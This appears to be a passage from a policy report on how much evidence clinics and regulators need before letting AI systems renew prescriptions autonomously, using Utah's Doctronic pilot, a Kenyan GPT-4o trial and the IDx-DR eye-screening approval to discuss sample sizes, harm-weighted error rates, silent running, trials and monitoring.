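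A system can also pass or fail by luck. One with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass the first gate about 13% of the time, while one with a rate of 1% would fail it about 11% of the time. If the company with the 3% system can try again after each failure, it has about a one in three chance of passing within three attempts. A gate therefore needs a rule for what happens after a failure, such as requiring the company to explain and fix the problem before it starts a new count.

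An overall figure also doesn't show which cases the system gets wrong. Doctronic's pilot covers 191 drugs, by Fierce Healthcare's count, so 250 cases average about 1.3 per drug. If every drug were equally likely to be requested, about 51 would not come up at all. Utah now counts 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs, which helps, but the cardiovascular class in the original list has about 40 drugs, so lisinopril would get about six cases if requests were evenly spread. Six cases without an error would rule out only error rates above about 39%.

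Suppose a system gets every renewal wrong for one drug that makes up 1% of requests. If it made no other errors, it would still pass a 98% gate about 89% of the time. The gate could also miss errors concentrated in a small group of patients, such as those with advanced kidney disease. The remedy is to include more of the difficult cases than a random sample would contain and report their results separately.

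### Agreement is not safety

Physicians and a system can make the same error, as when both rely on Utah's incomplete pharmacy records or follow the same outdated habit. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) notes more generally that several measures can agree because they share a bias.

Disagreements also differ in the harm they could cause. Two systems could each handle 250 renewals, with one disagreeing with physicians nine times, always about whether to supply 30 or 90 days of tablets, and the other disagreeing twice, both times because it renewed lisinopril for a pregnant patient. The first system would fail a gate requiring 98% agreement, with a score of 96.4%, while the second would pass with 99.2%.

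A harm-weighted error rate would reverse that result. Reviewers give each error a weight according to the harm it could do, add up the weights and divide by the number of cases. With a weight of 1 for a dispute over supply and 100 for a missed pregnancy, the first system scores 3.6 per 100 cases and the second scores 80. The weights depend on judgment, so the clinic should fix them before anyone sees the results. The score also varies widely in small samples, because one grave error can outweigh all the others. It works best alongside a short list of errors that stop the pilot the first time they occur.

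Blinded independent review deals with some of the other weaknesses of agreement rates. One clinician decides each case from the fullest available record, without seeing the system's decision. A second clinician then grades both decisions for potential harm, without knowing which came from the system. Reviewers who don't work for the company have less reason to be lenient. This method also measures the clinicians' error rate, which is needed to compare the system with current care. Blinded review takes more time than approving a proposal, so a clinic might use it for a random sample and for all high-risk cases.

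Even this kind of review grades decisions and leaves out what happened to patients. Doctronic's signed agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the company to report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient whose potassium rises slowly over three months may never contact the company, and the doctor who treats the problem may not know that an AI renewed the drug.

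### Better treatment plans, similar outcomes

A trial in Kenya shows why patient outcomes need to be tested separately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an AI assistant. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The assistant, which ran on GPT-4o, read what an officer entered in the record and automatically offered advice, which the officer could ignore.

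The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations found that officers with the assistant were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other officers' patients. Adjusting for differences between officers and clinics moved the estimate in the assistant's favor, but the difference was not statistically significant before or after the adjustment.

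*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), an earlier study of a nearly identical tool, found a similar pattern. In about 40,000 visits at the same network of clinics, there were fewer diagnostic and treatment errors with the tool but no significant difference in patient-reported outcomes. Most patients in primary care recover or stay stable whatever the treatment plan, so a better plan may make little visible difference within two weeks.

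Agweyu and colleagues also had a panel grade the safety of 1,000 pieces of advice that the assistant had given with its most serious type of alert. The panel rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 as clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, and the panel thought their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified in 716. The clinician may therefore be wrong when a clinician and an AI disagree, and the two can also agree on an error.

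The trial recorded 27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the assistant. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Detecting modest differences in hospitalisations and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients. They also say the result applies only to the version of the model tested, which newer ones have since replaced. Because officers made every decision, the trial is evidence about an assistant, not a system that acts alone.

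### Five kinds of evidence, in order

A clinic needs several kinds of evidence because no single study can reveal every fault. It makes sense to start with studies that put no patients at risk.

| Evidence | What happens | Faults it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs and stress tests | The system handles old or invented cases many times, with new wording, missing results and false entries | Instability, guessing when data are missing, statements that contradict the chart | How it handles the clinic's own requests |
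| Silent running | The system decides real requests, but nobody sees or uses its decisions | Hallucinations and omissions on current charts, poor calibration | How patients and staff respond to it |
| Prospective review | A clinician checks each decision before it takes effect | Failed handovers, reviewers who miss errors | What happens when nobody checks first |
| Controlled trial | Chance decides which patients or clinics use the system | Overall harm, including from errors that reviewers share | Very rare harms, later versions |
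| Monitoring | Staff check samples and follow patients' health | Gradual decline, faults after updates, rare harms | What would have happened without the system |

The tests in the first row are the cheapest and the only ones that can measure instability directly. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared AI systems with eight physicians on 150 simulated consultations. It ran its main system twice on every case but each general-purpose model only once. It recommends that future studies with real patients include repeated runs, extra complex cases, closer review wherever there is disagreement, and outcomes that matter to patients. Running 3,000 old cases ten times each gives a good measure of how stable the system is on those patients, but the evidence about other patients still comes from 3,000 independent cases, not 30,000.

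Ye and colleagues also suggest plotting a system's error rate against the share of cases it answers rather than declines. A clinic could use this curve to choose a threshold for escalation, then check during silent running whether the threshold still holds for current patients.

Silent running gives a fairer measure of agreement than prospective review, because the clinician never sees the system's proposal and can't be swayed by it. It works well when the system reads a message and a chart, but less well for a system like Doctronic's, which questions the patient and can't easily do so in secret. Staff could let the AI interview consenting patients, then have a clinician interview the same patients separately.

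A controlled trial has to be large to detect an increase in rare, serious harms. Suppose a serious event happens to 1 in 1,000 patients under ordinary care, and the system doubles that to 2. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting differences in common outcomes takes far fewer patients, so researchers testing blood pressure treatment could use a trial to measure how many patients reach a healthy pressure and rely on monitoring to detect the rarest harms.

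Checking a random sample of renewals is a good way to detect a general decline, but it often misses rare errors. If a system makes 10 serious errors in 10,000 renewals and staff check a random 10% of the renewals, there is a 35% chance that the sample contains none of the errors. If they check 5%, the chance is about 60%. A clinic should therefore also check every renewal for high-risk drugs and look for patients who later go to hospital.

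### A precedent from eye screening

Regulators have approved an autonomous medical AI based on a trial whose performance thresholds were set in advance. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial of IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. The system decides whether a patient has more than mild disease, and no doctor reads the photographs.

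The system's developers locked the software before the trial began. The researchers had discussed the pass marks with the FDA. The system had to detect more than 85% of people with the disease (sensitivity) and correctly rule it out in more than 82.5% of those without it (specificity). They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites, where ordinary staff took the photographs after brief training. An independent center in Wisconsin graded a separate, more detailed set of images without relying on the AI.

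The researchers could fully analyse 819 people. The system found 173 of the 198 who had the disease. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%, both above the required marks. But the 95% interval for sensitivity began at 81.8%, so the true sensitivity could be below the 85% mark. Gates for clinical agents have the same weakness if they are based only on the measured score. A stricter gate would require the lower end of the interval to reach the mark.

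The researchers also ran a worst-case analysis, recalculating the results as if the system had been wrong about all 40 people who lacked a complete grading from the center. Sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%, but these results still ruled out the levels defined in advance as inferior. Prescribing pilots could likewise count the system as wrong about patients who drop out or whose records never arrive.

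An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory, about ten points higher than in the clinics. The researchers attribute the gap partly to better reference images and partly to a less selective group of patients. The drop is a good reason to distrust a vendor's laboratory score, even for a mature product.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018 as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, for adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with retinopathy. But in February 2026 PHTI knew of no FDA-cleared product that started or adjusted blood pressure prescriptions without oversight. It also noted that the FDA now allows some changes to a model without a new submission.

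A fixed image classifier is a much easier case than a clinical agent. IDx-DR takes one kind of input, answers one question, and can reject photographs too poor to judge. As Mukundan and colleagues point out, retinopathy is a clearly defined disease with signs visible in the image, so experts can say what the right answer is. If the classifier raises a false alarm, a specialist can correct it at the eye examination that follows. A clinical agent may receive any message a patient can write, and then take several interdependent steps. No reading center can determine whether a prescription renewal was right, and a wrong one may lead directly to the patient receiving the drug.

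Doctronic's agreement also provides for continuous improvement during the pilot, including using clinical outcomes to train the AI. If the company changes the system after 125 of its first 250 cases, only 125 cases come from the version that moves to the next stage. Even if none of those cases contains a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 2.4%, compared with 1.2% if all 250 error-free cases came from the same version. A developer could avoid this by locking the system during each stage and making changes between stages.

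### How strict should the demands be?

PHTI's workshop produced one of the fuller statements of what evidence buyers and regulators should ask for. Participants wanted evidence standards to rise with clinical risk, and AI to be compared with the care local patients actually get, since only about half of patients receive the care that guidelines recommend. They also wanted studies to test the whole system, including devices and human oversight, and to favor health outcomes over steps in the process. For blood pressure, the outcomes could include how long patients take to bring it under control and whether they keep taking their drugs.

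The participants disagreed about how much evidence to require. Some thought randomized trials might be infeasible for every model, let alone every version. They also expected well-funded hospitals to ask for local testing and proof that a system is no worse than current care, while poorer ones might accept less if their patients had few alternatives. That is realistic, but the patients with the worst care could then get the least tested systems. A shared minimum would help. For example, every site could use the same repeated-run tests and list of forbidden errors, with a common fund paying the poorer clinics' share of the cost. PHTI's report calls for such minimums but doesn't put numbers on them.

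The rule of three can turn a judgment about harm into a number of cases. The rates in this table are only illustrations.

| Possible error | Can anyone reverse the harm? | Rate to rule out | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unsuitable acne cream | Usually, by stopping the cream | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Lisinopril without an overdue potassium test | Often, if a later test finds the problem | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
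| A dangerous dose of a blood thinner | Sometimes not, if it causes a major bleed | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

Whether a mistake can be reversed depends on how soon someone catches it, as well as on the drug. Less evidence is needed when a pharmacist or same-day reviewer can stop the mistake before the patient takes a tablet than when nobody checks until next month. Hard limits can also replace some of the test cases. If ordinary software prevents a system from changing the dose of a blood thinner, the clinic can test that software directly and doesn't need 30,000 renewals to show that the model would never output such a change.

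Evidence requirements can also be too strict. If clinicians make a certain serious error once in 1,000 renewals, requiring the AI to make it less than once in 10,000 would exclude a system that makes it once in 5,000, a fifth as often as clinicians. Requiring the AI to do better than clinicians is still reasonable at first, because the estimates are uncertain and one fault can affect every patient at once. But a regulator who wants a tenfold margin should say so and count the patients who go without treatment in the meantime.

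### What should reverse a permission?

A permission rests on evidence about a particular version, used for particular patients. When either changes, some of the evidence no longer applies.

After a model update, a clinic can rerun its repeated tests and return to prospective review until the new version has a record of its own. How much of the old record to keep depends on what changed. A new layout for the pharmacist's screen should leave the whole record in place, while a new language model should restart the count for any task in which the model makes the decision. Frequent updates therefore limit how safe anyone can show a system to be. At 1,000 renewals a week, a version that lasts two months handles about 8,700 cases, and even if it makes no errors in them, the clinic can't rule out an error rate of 1 in 3,000.

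When an AI system begins serving a new group of patients, its autonomy should be reset only for that group. If a clinic extends AI prescription renewals to people with kidney disease, clinicians can approve each renewal for those patients while the system keeps its existing permission for everyone else. The same applies to a new drug, a new language or a hospital whose records use a different format.

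A rise in overrides is harder to interpret because the number varies by chance. Suppose clinicians check 100 random renewals a week and normally override 1% of them. Investigating whenever there are four or more overrides in a week would produce a false alarm in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the true rate jumped to 5%, this rule would have about a 74% chance of detecting the change in the first week. A sudden fall in overrides is also worth investigating, since it may mean that reviewers have stopped reading.

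A serious event should pause the permission at once, even though one event is weak evidence about the overall rate. A pause takes some staff time, but continuing could repeat the harm. If investigators find a cause and the developer fixes it, the new version needs new evidence. If they find nothing to fix, the event stays in the count and the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes roughly 4,700 cases instead of 3,000.

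Withdrawing a permission does not undo the decisions the system has already made. Mukundan and colleagues list reconsidering affected decisions as a possible remedy when the evidence for a system fails. If a clinic discovers that its system has ignored overdue potassium tests since March, it should find every patient whose drug the system has renewed since then and offer them a test. The clinic can do this only if it has recorded which version of the system handled each request.

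Before a pilot begins, people need to agree on what would trigger a pause. When the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for Doctronic's pilot to stop, the signed agreement could not settle the dispute because it named no error rate or event that would require a pause.

### Can anyone collect this evidence without granting autonomy?

Supporters of faster progress object that a system can't be proven without some freedom to act. In its report, PHTI expects sandboxes, which are controlled trials of new products under relaxed rules, to become more important because they can produce evidence without a person involved in every decision.

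The objection is right that silent running and prospective review can show which decisions a system would make, but not what happens when nobody checks them first. Patients may answer less carefully when they know that no doctor will read the conversation. Pharmacists may query more or fewer prescriptions. A trial in which clinicians correct the errors can't measure how much harm those errors would have done.

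But a clinic can find most of the faults in this report, including instability, invented results and missed blood tests, without letting the system send anything. It could even collect 30,000 clean decisions under prospective review. Only the last part of the evidence requires autonomy, so the objection doesn't justify granting autonomy before the rest has been collected.

A pilot can also expand autonomy in proportion to the evidence so far. After 250 clean cases, a serious error rate of 1.2% is still possible, so 12 of the next 1,000 patients could receive a seriously wrong prescription. A thousand patients is therefore a large step for a first trial without prior approval. If the next stage covered only 250 patients, 3 could receive a seriously wrong prescription. The pilot could then double its total each time the record stayed clean, reaching 32,000 cases after seven doublings. At each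 step, the evidence would be consistent with at most about three serious errors among the new patients, and same-day review could catch some of those before anyone took the drug.

The design of the test matters as much as its size. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) calls each of its agreements "a controlled test", but Doctronic's has no comparison group of patients who renew their drugs in the usual way. A state could randomly assign eligible patients to automatic renewal or renewal by a clinician, then follow both groups long enough to compare missed doses, abnormal blood tests and hospital visits. Without that comparison, a pilot could run for years and still not show whether patients were better off.
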